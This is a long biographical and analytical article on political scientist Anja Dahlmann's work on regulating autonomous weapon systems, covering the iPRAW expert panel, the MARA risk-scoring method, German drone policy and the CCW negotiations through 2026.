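# Anja Dahlmann: a career in autonomous weapons policy, from SWP and iPRAW to IFSH

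## Education, posts and the problem she works on

Anja Dahlmann is a German political scientist who works on the international regulation of autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. She spent the first part of her career at Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin institute that advises the German parliament and government. There she came to head the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of experts that wrote recommendations for the states discussing these weapons at the United Nations. In October 2021 she became head of the Berlin office of IFSH, the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg. She has also been writing a doctoral thesis on the regulation of autonomous weapons since 2020.

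### The weapons

In an autonomous weapon system, software picks the target and fires. A person activates the weapon and sets limits, such as an area, a period of time and a type of target. The sensors then search, and the weapon attacks when their data match the target type. That person may not know which object it will hit, or when. With a remotely piloted drone, software may do much of the flying, but a person still watches the camera picture, picks the target and fires.

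The US Department of Defense uses much the same definition. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once active, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon can count as autonomous even if someone is able to stop the attack. Taken literally, the definition also covers some fairly old equipment, such as the guns warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Many documents use the term LAWS, short for lethal autonomous weapon systems, for the same thing.

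The main legal worry comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from fighters, and to refrain from an attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Both duties require judging the particular situation, because a fighter may be surrendering or a bus may have pulled up beside a targeted tank. If nobody looks at the situation before the weapon fires, it is unclear who made the judgement and who answers for a mistake. Supporters of the technology reply that a machine doesn't panic or tire and might hit more precisely than a soldier. That may be true for some tasks, but it doesn't settle who is responsible.

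### The talks in Geneva

States discuss all this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The CCW is a framework convention, with general terms in the main text and five separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, so states can add a protocol for a new weapon without starting a new treaty from scratch. They have also used it for preventive arms control, which limits a weapon before armies procure and deploy it. A 1995 protocol, for example, prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people. The large military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, are all parties, so rules made there would bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, provided those countries agreed to them.

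The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. Despite its name, its members are government delegations, mostly diplomats with legal and military advisers. They draft texts and report to the meetings of the treaty's parties. Both the GGE and those meetings decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as an Associated Press reporter notes in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

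The CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 shows what this does to a text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracked the wording through the week. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had been proposed to replace "negotiate". At around two on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The remaining decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

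Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a binding treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account of the result agrees with the news reports. The GGE will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

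### Human control

A ban on autonomous weapons requires a definition, which is hard to settle when some governments already own weapons close to the limit of what it would cover. The phrase "human control" shifts the focus to the role of people. Whatever the technology, they should understand the weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to decide whether to use force and to answer for that decision. This fits existing law, which places its duties on people. Governments can also accept the phrase easily because they don't have to say which of their own weapons would fail to meet that standard.

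In *The Debate on a Regulation of AWS*, her slides for an April 2024 talk, Dahlmann listed the points that positions in the debate have in common. One was a human role "at the center of considerations" in the design, development and use of a weapon. The slides also refer to an "appropriate level of human involvement" over the weapon's whole life cycle. That phrase leaves open whether an operator must see each target before the weapon fires or may approve a type of target in advance, and how large an area the weapon may search and for how long. Specialists call turning the principle into requirements of this kind operationalisation, and the agreement does not extend to it. Dahlmann and two SWP colleagues, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan and Lydia Wachs, made this point in the title of a 2021 paper, roughly "Autonomous weapon systems and human control: consensus on the concept, lack of clarity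 on operationalisation" in English.

### From Göttingen to SWP

Dahlmann received her M.A. in political science from the University of Göttingen in 2013, with international and European law as an additional subject, according to her CV on the IFSH website. The combination suits autonomous weapons policy, where much of the argument is about what the law of war already requires.

She then worked at SWP, though her vita gives no start date and lists only her last position there. Her earliest title in IFSH's *Books and Edited Volumes* is a 2015 paper she wrote with Marcel Dickow and three others on MARA, a method for assessing the risk from autonomy in a weapon. SWP published it as a working paper, so she was probably there by then. IFSH also published it in its own series, six years before hiring her.

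Her titles at SWP changed over time. A 2017 speaker profile from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, *Anja Dahlmann*, describes her as an SWP researcher then focusing on iPRAW. The European Leadership Network's undated profile, *Anja Dahlmann*, lists her as an associate at SWP and principal researcher of the panel. By the end of her time there, she was a researcher in SWP's security policy group and head of the iPRAW project, according to Science Media Center's *Anja Dahlmann*. None of these profiles says when she became head of the panel.

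SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, gets most of its money from a yearly grant in the Federal Chancellery's budget and raises more for individual projects. The Federal Foreign Office funded iPRAW in this way. SWP writes mainly for members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and ministry officials. According to IFSH, Dahlmann worked on autonomous weapons and humanitarian arms control at SWP and advised parliament, government and others. Humanitarian arms control limits weapons because of the harm they do to people, whereas older arms control mostly aimed at a stable balance between rival powers.

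### IFSH and the Berlin office

IFSH, founded in 1971, is a peace research institute that studies the conditions under which peace and security come about. It also runs a master's programme in Peace and Security Studies, which took in 24 students in autumn 2025, and doctoral candidates work alongside its staff. IFSH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, puts the staff at more than 70 and the annual budget at around seven million euros. The city of Hamburg provides almost two thirds of the money. The rest comes from project grants, whose sources include the Foreign Office and the German Research Foundation.

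Policy advice is therefore SWP's main task, while IFSH does it in addition to research and teaching. IFSH calls it "transfer" and treats it as a basic part of its work, but its headquarters are in Hamburg, nearly 300 kilometres from the ministries. It opened the Berlin office in 2019 to be closer to them.

In May 2021, IFSH advertised for a head of the office, the job Dahlmann took next (IFSH 2021). The role involved running a small team, presenting research results to politicians and experts, and doing research on arms control and new technologies. Applicants needed a finished or nearly finished doctorate, or comparable work experience. The contract was to run until the end of June 2023, and IFSH aimed to extend it. The office depended on a project called Arms Control and New Technologies, which at that point had funding until the end of 2022. The project was supported by the Foreign Office,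 which had also funded iPRAW.

Dahlmann started in early October 2021 as both head of the office and researcher in the project. In its notice of the appointment, IFSH introduced her as an expert on humanitarian arms control, and she said the office "especially strengthens the practical orientation of IFSH". She continued to work on the same subject and follow the CCW negotiations.

### The doctoral project

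By the time she moved, she had been working for almost two years on her thesis, which IFSH says she began in January 2020. Its main title is *The International Arms Control Debate about an Emerging Technology*, and its subject is the regulation of autonomous weapons. Her supervisor is Elvira Rosert, a junior professor of International Relations at the University of Hamburg and IFSH. On her university page, Rosert calls international norms "a promise of a better world". According to her IFSH profile, she did her doctoral research on the prohibitions of cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and landmines, and now studies the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons.

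In her thesis, Dahlmann studies how such norms, or shared expectations about how states ought to behave, develop. Some norms become treaties, as happened with landmines, while others win wide approval but never become binding. Most researchers on the subject can look back from a known outcome. Dahlmann chose a case whose outcome was open when she began and is still open after the conference of November 2026.

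There is no sign that she has finished her doctorate. The annual report for 2025 gives a completion month for several other doctoral projects but only a starting date for hers. In late November 2026, IFSH's page *The Berlin Office* put "Dr" before several colleagues' names but not before hers. She could have finished without yet using the title, since German universities generally allow it only after the thesis is published. IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* lists an article of hers from 20 September 2026 in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, "Contesting control: Mechanisms of norm stagnation in the CCW debate on autonomous weapon systems". Its topic is close to that of her thesis, but IFSH's listing does not connect the two.

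### Her present position

As of early December 2026, Dahlmann holds the title of head of the IFSH Berlin office, but it is uncertain whether she is working there. The staff list in IFSH's report for 2025 marks her as "pausiert" (paused) in that post and lists her again under the research area as paused since 11 March 2025. The report gives end dates for two colleagues who are also marked as paused, but it gives no end date or reason for Dahlmann.

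The office's web page can't show that she has returned. In late November 2026 IFSH still wrote there that she heads the Berlin office and conducts research on autonomous weapons, and the page was recent enough to mention a colleague who joined in 2026. But IFSH evidently keeps naming her as head during the pause, because the annual report's chapter on the Berlin office does so too, without mentioning the pause noted in the same report's staff list. The article of September 2026 can't show that she has returned either, since journals often publish work long after it was written.

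Meanwhile, IFSH has looked for someone to run the office permanently. IFSH's *Leitung Berliner Büro / Transfer und Politikdialog (m/w/d)* (2026) offers a full-time post from 1 January 2027, with applications due by 12 August 2026. A job board reposted the text in June 2026 and wrongly named a property company as the employer, but the wording and the contact person are IFSH's.

The advertised job is permanent, whereas the one Dahlmann took in 2021 began as a fixed-term contract tied to a project. The new head is to raise money and build networks for the whole institute, and the listed duties no longer include research on arms control. IFSH mentions a growth strategy with funding from Hamburg. The city's parliament voted in autumn 2025 to support the institute's application to join the Leibniz Association, a group of research institutes that the federal government and the states fund jointly.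 The advertisement does not mention Dahlmann, and no appointment had become public by early December 2026.

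## Assessing weapons and advising the government with Marcel Dickow

Dahlmann wrote her first major publications on autonomous weapons with Marcel Dickow, a physicist who headed the International Security division at SWP. In 2015 they and three colleagues proposed a formula for scoring the risk posed by a weapon's autonomy. By 2019 the two had turned away from measuring degrees of autonomy and were urging the German government to define human control.

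Dickow studied physics at the Technical University of Berlin and took a master's degree in Peace and Security Studies at the University of Hamburg, according to *Marcel Dickow*, a speaker profile from the Berlin digital conference re:publica. He has worked on defence technology since 2009, and coordinated iPRAW while at SWP. He later moved to the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), where an organisation chart lists him as head of the unit for digital transformation and Green IT. He now heads the department for science, policy and society at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. He probably moved there after May 2024, when re:publica still introduced him as an Environment Agency official.

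### From arms races to a scoring system

The idea behind the formula came from a problem in preventive arms control. In *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015) asked why states had not agreed on limits for military robots while few were in service. They used two game theory models. In a prisoner's dilemma, two states both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but each fears that the other will cheat. They can still cooperate by answering restraint with restraint, because new weapons take years to develop and each side has time to react. In a deadlock, both states prefer the arms race.

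The three authors thought there was a deadlock over robotics, since the leading states saw mainly its military advantages. They took some hope from the history of missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union had also wanted an arms race there, until scientists persuaded first one government and then the other that it would make both less safe. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

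States that wanted an agreement would still have to define what it covered. Robots come in too many forms to ban by type, and much of the technology is civilian. The article therefore proposed a list of criteria with thresholds, so that states could ban a weapon for a dangerous combination of abilities.

### How MARA works

Dickow and Dahlmann, then a research assistant at SWP, quantified this in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (2015). Their co-authors were Christian Alwardt of IFSH, Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich and Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. The Federal Foreign Office helped fund the research.

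They used "risk" mainly to mean how little control people keep over a weapon combined with how much military power it has, since that power affects international stability. They scored 14 characteristics from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The last group of characteristics, exposure, covers the danger that an enemy breaks into the weapon's communications and turns it on its owner or on civilians. The table gives the ends of each scale and the scores for Guardium, an Israeli unmanned ground vehicle.

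| Group | Characteristic | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Guardium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Range | Fixed in place | Reaches space | 5 |
| Physical | Time in use without maintenance | Under a minute | Over ten years | 4 |
| Physical | Speed | Immobile | 7–8 km per second | 4 |
| Armament | Weapon range | Fixed in place | Reaches space | 3 |
| Armament | Kill radius | The target only | Over 100 km | 3 |
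| Armament | Shots before rearming | One | Unlimited | 5 |
| Human relevance | Human control | Remote cockpit | None | 3 |
| Information processing | Sensor coverage | A tenth of a sphere | The whole sphere | 4 |
| Information processing | Kinds of sensor | One | Ten or more | 3 |
| Information processing | Interaction with surroundings | Can only turn | Takes strategic decisions | 4 |
| Information processing | Mission tasking | Cannot tell targets apart | Ranks targets strategically | 3 |
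| Exposure | Range of communication link | Wired | Geostationary satellite | 6 |
| Exposure | Direction of signal | Wired | All directions | 8 |
| Exposure | Encryption | Strategic grade | None | 5 |

The formula adds up all 14 scores and then counts three of them again, because the authors considered these the most important for autonomy:

MARA = sum of all 14 scores + n × (human control + interaction with surroundings + mission tasking)

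The factor n sets how much extra weight the three get. The authors suggested n = 1, which counts them double and makes the highest possible score 140 + 30 = 170. They gave results as a percentage of that maximum.

Guardium entered service with the Israeli army in 2008, and its manufacturer advertised it as fully autonomous. The researchers found few details about its software and assumed that it could drive along programmed routes but that a person controlled its weapons. Its 14 scores add up to 60, and the three autonomy scores, 3, 4 and 3, add another 10. The total is 70 out of 170 points, or 41.2%, well below what the advertising suggests.

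Guardium's score of 4 for time in use looks wrong. According to the paper, Guardium can drive for 103 hours at a stretch, which is a 6 on that scale. With the correction it would have 72 points, or 42.4%, so the mistake makes little difference here.

Comparing two generations of drone is more informative. The Reaper, a remotely piloted American drone, scored 72. A future drone for aircraft carriers, extrapolated from the US Navy's UCLASS programme, scored 107. The two have similar ranges and weapons. Of the 35 points between them, 32 come from reduced human control, better information processing and the extra weight on autonomy.

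### Can the scores be trusted?

Dickow and colleagues acknowledged that many of their values were estimates, because armed forces keep the data secret, and that eleven weapons were too few for firm conclusions. They proposed taking a closer look at any weapon that scored 50% or more, but called this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary" and left politicians to set the actual one. They wanted other researchers to enter better data and test the method.

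Only three of the eleven reached 50%: the future carrier drone, an imagined robot insect that poisons people, and a swarm of such insects. None was in service. The authors thought this made the threshold plausible, since most people agreed that autonomous weapons did not exist yet. This reasoning is rather circular, and it also depends on what one calls an autonomous weapon. Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The authors gave it a 9 for human control because a person can only abort the whole mission. Yet its total score of 80 is lower than the 83 for the Eurofighter, a jet with a pilot on board.

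The authors included the Eurofighter as a test and said that its score had no real meaning. They also tested an antipersonnel mine, which got a 10 for human control, the worst possible score, but had the lowest total, 42. They noted that this did not make mines harmless, but it points to a weakness in adding up the scores. Low speed and short range can offset a lack of human control in the total. The law does not allow this, because an attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters whatever the weapon's range. The steps on the scales are also hard to compare. One more kind of sensor adds as much to the total as one step up in speed, but nobody has shown that the two are equally dangerous.

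The best reply is that the formula is transparent, so anyone who dislikes the weights can change them and see what happens. With n = 2, the same three weapons stay above 50%, and Harpy moves ahead of the Eurofighter, at 47.5% to 45%. That stability counts in the method's favour, but it doesn't hold for every weight. Without any extra weight on autonomy, the Eurofighter rises to 54% and the single robot insect falls below 50%. With n = 3, a swarm of armed boats, also assessed in the paper, scores exactly 50%. MARA therefore seems useful for comparing similar weapons, such as a drone and its successor, but much less useful for deciding which weapons to ban.

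Others have avoided scores. CNA (2021), a US research organisation, wrote each risk as a question. Procurement staff can turn the questions into requirements for a manufacturer, and commanders can go through them before an operation. Someone still has to decide which answers rule a weapon out, but nobody has to combine properties such as speed and human control into a single score.

### The 2019 study

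In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) addressed the German government and parliament directly. SWP published the study in German in January and in English in March. SWP reviews such studies before publication, but it did not review working papers like the one on MARA.

They defined autonomous weapons in the usual way, but they were less concerned about existing air defence, which works in simple, clearly structured surroundings, than about weapons that could cope with complex, changing ones. They also wrote that what mattered was which functions a machine took over from a person, not its degree of autonomy. This was quite a change from MARA, although they still thought that range, speed and armament could help show the risk of an arms race or an escalating conflict.

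Looking at functions also means considering assistance systems, which Dahlmann and Dickow thought the political debate neglected. These systems filter sensor data and offer an operator a few options. The operator makes the final choice but may not know how the software arrived at the options. A rule that only requires a person to press the button would not solve this problem. Dahlmann and Dickow therefore wanted human control throughout the targeting cycle, in which armed forces find, identify and track a target, plan and carry out the attack, and assess the result.

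They accepted that autonomy has military advantages. A weapon that needs no constant radio link can react faster and operate where signals don't reach, and one person could supervise a whole swarm. But they doubted some of the usual promises, such as lower costs and greater precision. Machine learning needs a lot of training data, and there is no military equivalent of the internet to supply it. Armed forces would also depend more on private companies. At the time, the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, leased Heron drones that only the manufacturer's staff were allowed to launch and land.

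If one side's weapons react within moments, its opponents will feel they need autonomous weapons too, and people will have less time to correct a machine's mistake before a crisis escalates. Dahlmann and Dickow also feared that governments would use force more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. They based this on earlier work by Sauer and Schörnig on why democracies find unmanned weapons attractive, but conceded that nobody had published an empirical study of whether the military threshold for using force really falls.

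They argue first that programmers may never manage to turn the abstract duties of international humanitarian law into rules for a machine. Second, even if programmers did, a person would still have to make the decision, because the law addresses people. The second argument is more important because it would hold even if the technology improved, though it doesn't settle how early that person may decide.

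The ethical argument is about human dignity. A robot doesn't understand what it means to kill someone, so it treats the person it selects as a data point. Dahlmann and Dickow held that this violates the dignity of soldiers as well as civilians, and that no technical progress could change it. Their argument requires a person capable of moral judgement to choose the target and understand what that choice means. It therefore doesn't apply to a missile whose target was chosen by such a person, even though the missile doesn't understand death either. Readers who judge weapons only by the number of people they kill will not be convinced. Dahlmann acknowledged this split in *Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a commentary she wrote for the European Leadership Network at around the same time. She explained that someone who weighs up consequences might set the loss of dignity against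 possible gains, while someone who believes in absolute duties would reject the weapons outright.

### Why Germany should go first

The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 to work for an international ban. But Germany had no working definition of the weapons it wanted to ban, and the defence ministry's White Paper of 2016 did not mention military robotics. This made Germany's position hard to negotiate with. Like most CCW members, Germany rejected any definition broad enough to cover existing systems.

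Dahlmann and Dickow therefore advised the government to first define what it meant by human control, for example in a strategy document from the defence ministry. They chose this ministry because it would be the one to use such weapons, and they pointed to the US Department of Defense, which had set out its own definition in a directive. The document would settle the definitions, specify how the Bundeswehr may use autonomous functions, and set limits for German military research. The Bundestag could then debate the draft and back its principles with a resolution.

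Asking the ministry, as the future user, to write the definition is risky because it might choose one that leaves all its own plans untouched. The debate in parliament would offer some protection against that. Dahlmann and Dickow also recommended a public hearing of the defence committee, because the Bundestag had so far talked almost only about armed drones.

### The EU and the United Nations

A German definition would also have helped in Brussels. EU members disagreed so much that in Geneva they could jointly state little more than that international humanitarian law applies. Austria wanted a ban, while the United Kingdom, then still a member, opposed any regulation. France and Germany stood in between and had proposed a political declaration in 2017. Dahlmann and Dickow thought these countries could agree on human control. They asked for a Common Position, a line all member states would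 take in the CCW, that would at least demand human control and preferably propose what it should look like. In her commentary, Dahlmann added that the European Parliament, which had called for a ban in September 2018, should keep pressing the other EU institutions.

They also wanted the EU to stop paying for research that contributes to autonomous weapons, and to fund research on keeping such systems under human control. A November 2018 draft of the rules for the European Defence Fund, which supports joint military research, only required projects to respect international law. In March 2019, negotiators agreed to exclude from funding lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. Two years later this exclusion was still in the draft regulation, according to *What Europe can do towards regulating autonomous weapons* (2021), a talk by an adviser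 to the campaign group Article 36. The exclusion is close to what Dahlmann and Dickow had recommended, but members of the European Parliament were already demanding it, so not much of the credit belongs to the study.

Dahlmann and Dickow expected a compromise at the United Nations. They considered a binding ban unlikely because decisions required consensus and the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea were opposed. A political declaration on human control seemed achievable, but states might sign it and stop negotiating, so Dahlmann wanted it to include a commitment to further talks and reviews. The two also warned that if states did not agree within one or two years, the process might leave the UN, as the talks on landmines and cluster munitions had done. Almost eight years later, the CCW is still working on a text.

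### Arming the Heron TP

The question of autonomy arose in a specific case in 2020, when the Bundestag had to decide whether to arm five Heron TP drones that Germany was leasing from Israel. A crew flies these drones by remote control. The defence ministry favoured arming them and argued in its report on the debate, BMVg (2020), that armed drones would protect German soldiers and could help to protect civilians.

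In *Heron TP*, Dahlmann (2020) found the step fairly unproblematic in itself. The ministry's rules placed the pilots in the country of deployment, which reduced their distance from the fighting. She called the protection of soldiers a very strong argument but expected only limited benefits. Five drones could not guard every convoy and camp, and the slow Heron TP would be easy to shoot down in a war against a well-equipped army.

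She was more worried about future systems. Germany was already developing the Eurodrone and the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned combination of a fighter jet, drones and a shared data network. Each new model could move a few more functions from the ground station to the aircraft, and each step would make sense because it made the drone faster or harder to jam. Germany might therefore end up with an autonomous weapon without anyone ever deciding to buy one.

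Dahlmann therefore wanted the Bundestag to watch both projects closely. FCAS already had a working group on responsible technology, run by Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute. She was a member herself but wrote that a body led by industry was not enough. She again asked for a defence ministry strategy. In 2019 she had wanted the ministry to write a draft for parliament to debate. Now she wanted the Bundestag to pass a resolution first and the ministry to base its strategy on that. She suggested starting from a report on autonomous weapons by parliament's office for technology assessment.

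Opposition from the Social Democrats stalled the plan to arm the drones until after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022). On 6 April 2022 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the plan, with about 150 million euros set aside, Jennings (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. The purchase included 140 missiles, 60 of them for training, and a draft resolution allowed combat use only with parliament's explicit approval, Nienaber reported for Bloomberg. That requirement gives the Bundestag a say over where the drones are used in combat, but not over how autonomous later models become. The technology assessment report that Dahlmann had recommended was on the defence committee's agenda five weeks after the budget committee's approval, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 11. Sitzung* (2022).

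## Running the expert panel iPRAW

SWP founded iPRAW in March 2017, eight months before the GGE first met formally. The panel was to give the delegations in Geneva expertise and recommendations on the software, military practice, ethics and law involved in autonomous weapons. The Federal Foreign Office paid for it. At first SWP organised it jointly with the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which works largely for the US government. By 2021 SWP was organising it alone.

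### Members and meetings

The organisers chose members for their expertise and to cover a range of professions and regions. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) lists twenty members from thirteen countries, including engineers, lawyers, political scientists and specialists in ethics and military operations. One worked at a Chinese military university, another at a Moscow think tank and a third at an Israeli security institute. The panel could therefore test its ideas on people from countries that Germany would have to persuade, though these members did not speak for their governments.

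The panel's membership was geographically uneven. Nine of its twenty members worked in Germany or the United States, and none worked in Latin America, where several governments wanted a binding treaty. The Chinese member missed the meeting on which the report was based.

iPRAW originally planned seven meetings over two years, each lasting two and a half days at SWP in Berlin. The members, who included experts from rival countries, met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Between meetings they drafted papers with recommendations that all of them could accept, and they planned to point out any major disagreements that remained.

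The panel published its reports online and presented them in Geneva. On 9 April 2018, during a GGE meeting, members presented their third report at a side event summarised in Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). Dickow explained human control, Dahlmann spoke about weapons with very little of it, and the German ambassador closed the session. In 2019 the panel addressed the GGE itself. For delegates with less time, iPRAW's *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS* (2020) set out the recommendations in four pages.

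### Who led the panel

Dickow led the panel at first and still signed as its coordinator in November 2019. Dahlmann, a co-founder and the panel's principal researcher, became its head sometime between then and her move to IFSH in October 2021.

Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, an expert in international law, took over that same month. She had joined iPRAW in 2020 after working at the University of Linz, according to *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, her profile at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. Dahlmann stayed on as a member, and SWP's *From Eye in the Sky to Killer Robots* (2022), a podcast by the panel, still listed her as one in June 2022.

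The panel was supposed to finish by the end of 2018, but the Foreign Office kept funding it. By August 2021 it was due to end in June 2022, and it probably ended around then. An SWP paper of July 2022 still lists Hoffberger-Pippan as head, but the paper is a translation of an earlier German text. She moved to the Austrian foreign ministry the same year.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler thought it very likely that the GGE would be declared a failure after its July meeting. Russia had boycotted the March round, soon after invading Ukraine. The forecast was too pessimistic about the group's survival, since it is still drafting in 2026, but no rules had been agreed when iPRAW ended.

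### The early reports on technology

Dahlmann and Dickow edited the first two reports. In *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (2017), the panel used the US military's six-step version of the targeting cycle as its framework. It thought important decisions arose at every step, including the last, when a wounded or surrendering fighter may no longer be a lawful target.

In the second report, members avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggests that a machine understands things and has intentions. They used "computational methods" instead and explained how these can fail. A network trained on North American birds will be unreliable with Antarctic penguins, however large and accurate its training set. An army has the same problem if its next war differs from the data its systems were trained on.

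Mistakes also add up along the targeting cycle. The panel gave no figures, but if each of the six steps worked 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole sequence would work only about 74% of the time. The errors may not be independent, because a wrong identification at the start can cause errors in every later step.

Predictability is another difficulty, because commanders need to know what a weapon will do, but an enemy who also knows can deceive it. Inspecting the software would not be enough, since a trained system's behaviour also depends on its data, and there may be far too much data for anyone to check.

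The report's description of these methods as too demanding for most time-critical tasks is now dated, because image recognition has improved a lot since 2017. Its argument about unfamiliar surroundings is still more convincing, particularly in war, where the enemy has a reason to create them.

### Human control in design and in use

The panel then shifted its focus from the limits of machines to the requirements for human control. It named two elements, situational understanding and the option to intervene. A weapon's design has to make both possible ("control by design"), and the people using it must be able to exercise them ("control in use"). Peter Asaro, speaking to the GGE for a group of scientists in March 2019, welcomed this distinction. He was a member of the panel, so his praise doesn't show that the idea had spread far.

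In its 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW used two air defence systems to explain why it started from control and not from a definition of autonomy. The systems work the same way technically but need different kinds of control. Both shoot down incoming munitions without human intervention, but one also fires back at the place the munitions came from. Good design and continued supervision may be enough for the system that only intercepts. Before the other system fires back, somebody has to understand the situation at the launch site and make a legal judgement.

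The panel's August 2019 report, iPRAW (2019), linked control to the legal concept of an attack. This matters because the law requires judgements about each attack. If a weapon strikes several targets over several hours, it isn't obvious whether one judgement at the start covers them all.

The middle column of the table gives the panel's requirements. The right-hand column applies them to an anti-tank loitering munition, which circles in search of a target as Harpy does.

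| Element | Requirement | For the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, by design | The interface lets the operator see why the system produced a result | The screen shows a live picture and what the software has recognised as a tank |
| Understanding, in use | The operator knows the surroundings and the state of the weapon | Someone watches the picture and notices a bus next to the tank, or a malfunction |
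| Intervention, by design | If something fails, responsibilities are clear and the use of force stops at once | There is an abort command, and the munition does not attack after losing its radio link |
| Intervention, in use | A person can step in in time | The operator is not supervising so many munitions that the command comes too late |

The operator doesn't have to understand the code. But the rule about the radio link is a serious drawback for an army, because under it, a munition can no longer attack when the enemy jams its communications.

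Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether anyone exercised control. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, ICRC (2023), discusses the Kargu-2, a loitering munition that forces affiliated with the Libyan government reportedly used in March 2020. A UN panel of experts appeared to classify it as a lethal autonomous weapon. Most manufacturers say that an operator controls the release of force, but some also hint that their weapons could attack without one. The same munition may therefore meet the requirements on some missions but not others.

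### Agreement on the concept

*Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs 2021), an SWP paper published in April 2021, addressed how strict the requirements for human control should be. It compared what governments meant when they agreed that people must keep a decisive role in military killing.

Germany told the GGE that an operator must know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two interact, but does not need constant physical control. Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to decide what it meant. The United States rejected the term because it understood "control" as direct manual intervention, which might hinder an operation. It preferred "judgment" and cared more about whether an attack's effects matched the commander's intention, something autonomous functions might even help with. China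 also endorsed human control, but the three authors doubted its commitment, given its military ambitions in AI.

This had consequences outside Geneva. Germany, France and Spain were developing FCAS, the planned combat aircraft system, but had not agreed on limits for its autonomous functions. In a joint NATO operation, American forces might use highly automated procedures that Germany considered unlawful or unethical.

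Dahlmann and colleagues thought that no single definition could fit every case, because the right kind of control depends on the task (the type of target and the duration of the attack), the target's surroundings, and how closely people and machine work together. These factors affect each other. Fairly loose supervision might do if the loitering munition searches an empty stretch of desert for tanks for twenty minutes, but if it searches a town for days, someone needs to follow events closely and be able to change the plan.

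The paper applied the same reasoning to MANTIS, a German air defence system with a mode that lets it fire without human intervention, and concluded that in many contexts the system was under sufficient human control even in that mode. This is sensible, but it also shows how flexible the concept of human control is. A government that wants to keep a weapon can argue that the context makes up for a lack of supervision.

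### Binding rules and flexible details

The panel set out its approach to regulation in *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021), a 30-page report that Dahlmann edited. Its three building blocks are the challenges a regulation has to address, the human element at the regulation's core, and the elements of the regulation itself.

The idea was to separate general rules from specifications. In her April 2024 slides, which refer to the report, Dahlmann presented this as one option for the negotiations. Hard law, such as a new CCW protocol, would contain the general rules, and soft law, which does not bind states, the specifications. The framework would include requirements for design, development and use, measures for transparency or verification, and reviews with an advisory board.

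For the loitering munition, a protocol might require that a person understands the situation and can intervene. A separate document could then suggest how long the munition may search and how many munitions one operator may supervise. States could update these specifications as the technology changes, without ratifying a new treaty each time. But the details are what states disagree about. Russia could accept a general duty of human control, ignore the specifications and interpret the duty as it liked. Splitting the rules this way would therefore make an agreement easier to reach but would not settle what human control requires in practice.

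### Objections to building on human control

Many campaigners wanted clear prohibitions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) too relied on human control. The proposed treaty would cover all weapons that select targets by processing sensor data and prohibit those without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2021) also wanted to ban any of these weapons that target people. States had banned cluster munitions as one category, but the three SWP authors, like Dickow in 2015, thought autonomous weapons were too varied for that.

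But this reply does not work against a ban on targeting people, which needs no list of machines. Dahlmann's argument about human dignity, from the 2019 study with Dickow, even seems to support such a ban. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, many delegations now distinguish weapons that are inherently incompatible with the law, and must be prohibited, from those that need regulation. States have not formally adopted this "two-tier" approach.

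Other governments saw no need for new law. Russia opposed adding to the existing rules. The US government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) started from the premise that international humanitarian law already applies fully, and treated the GGE's eleven non-binding principles as a framework for responsible development. On this view, states can deal with the risks by checking each new weapon before using it.

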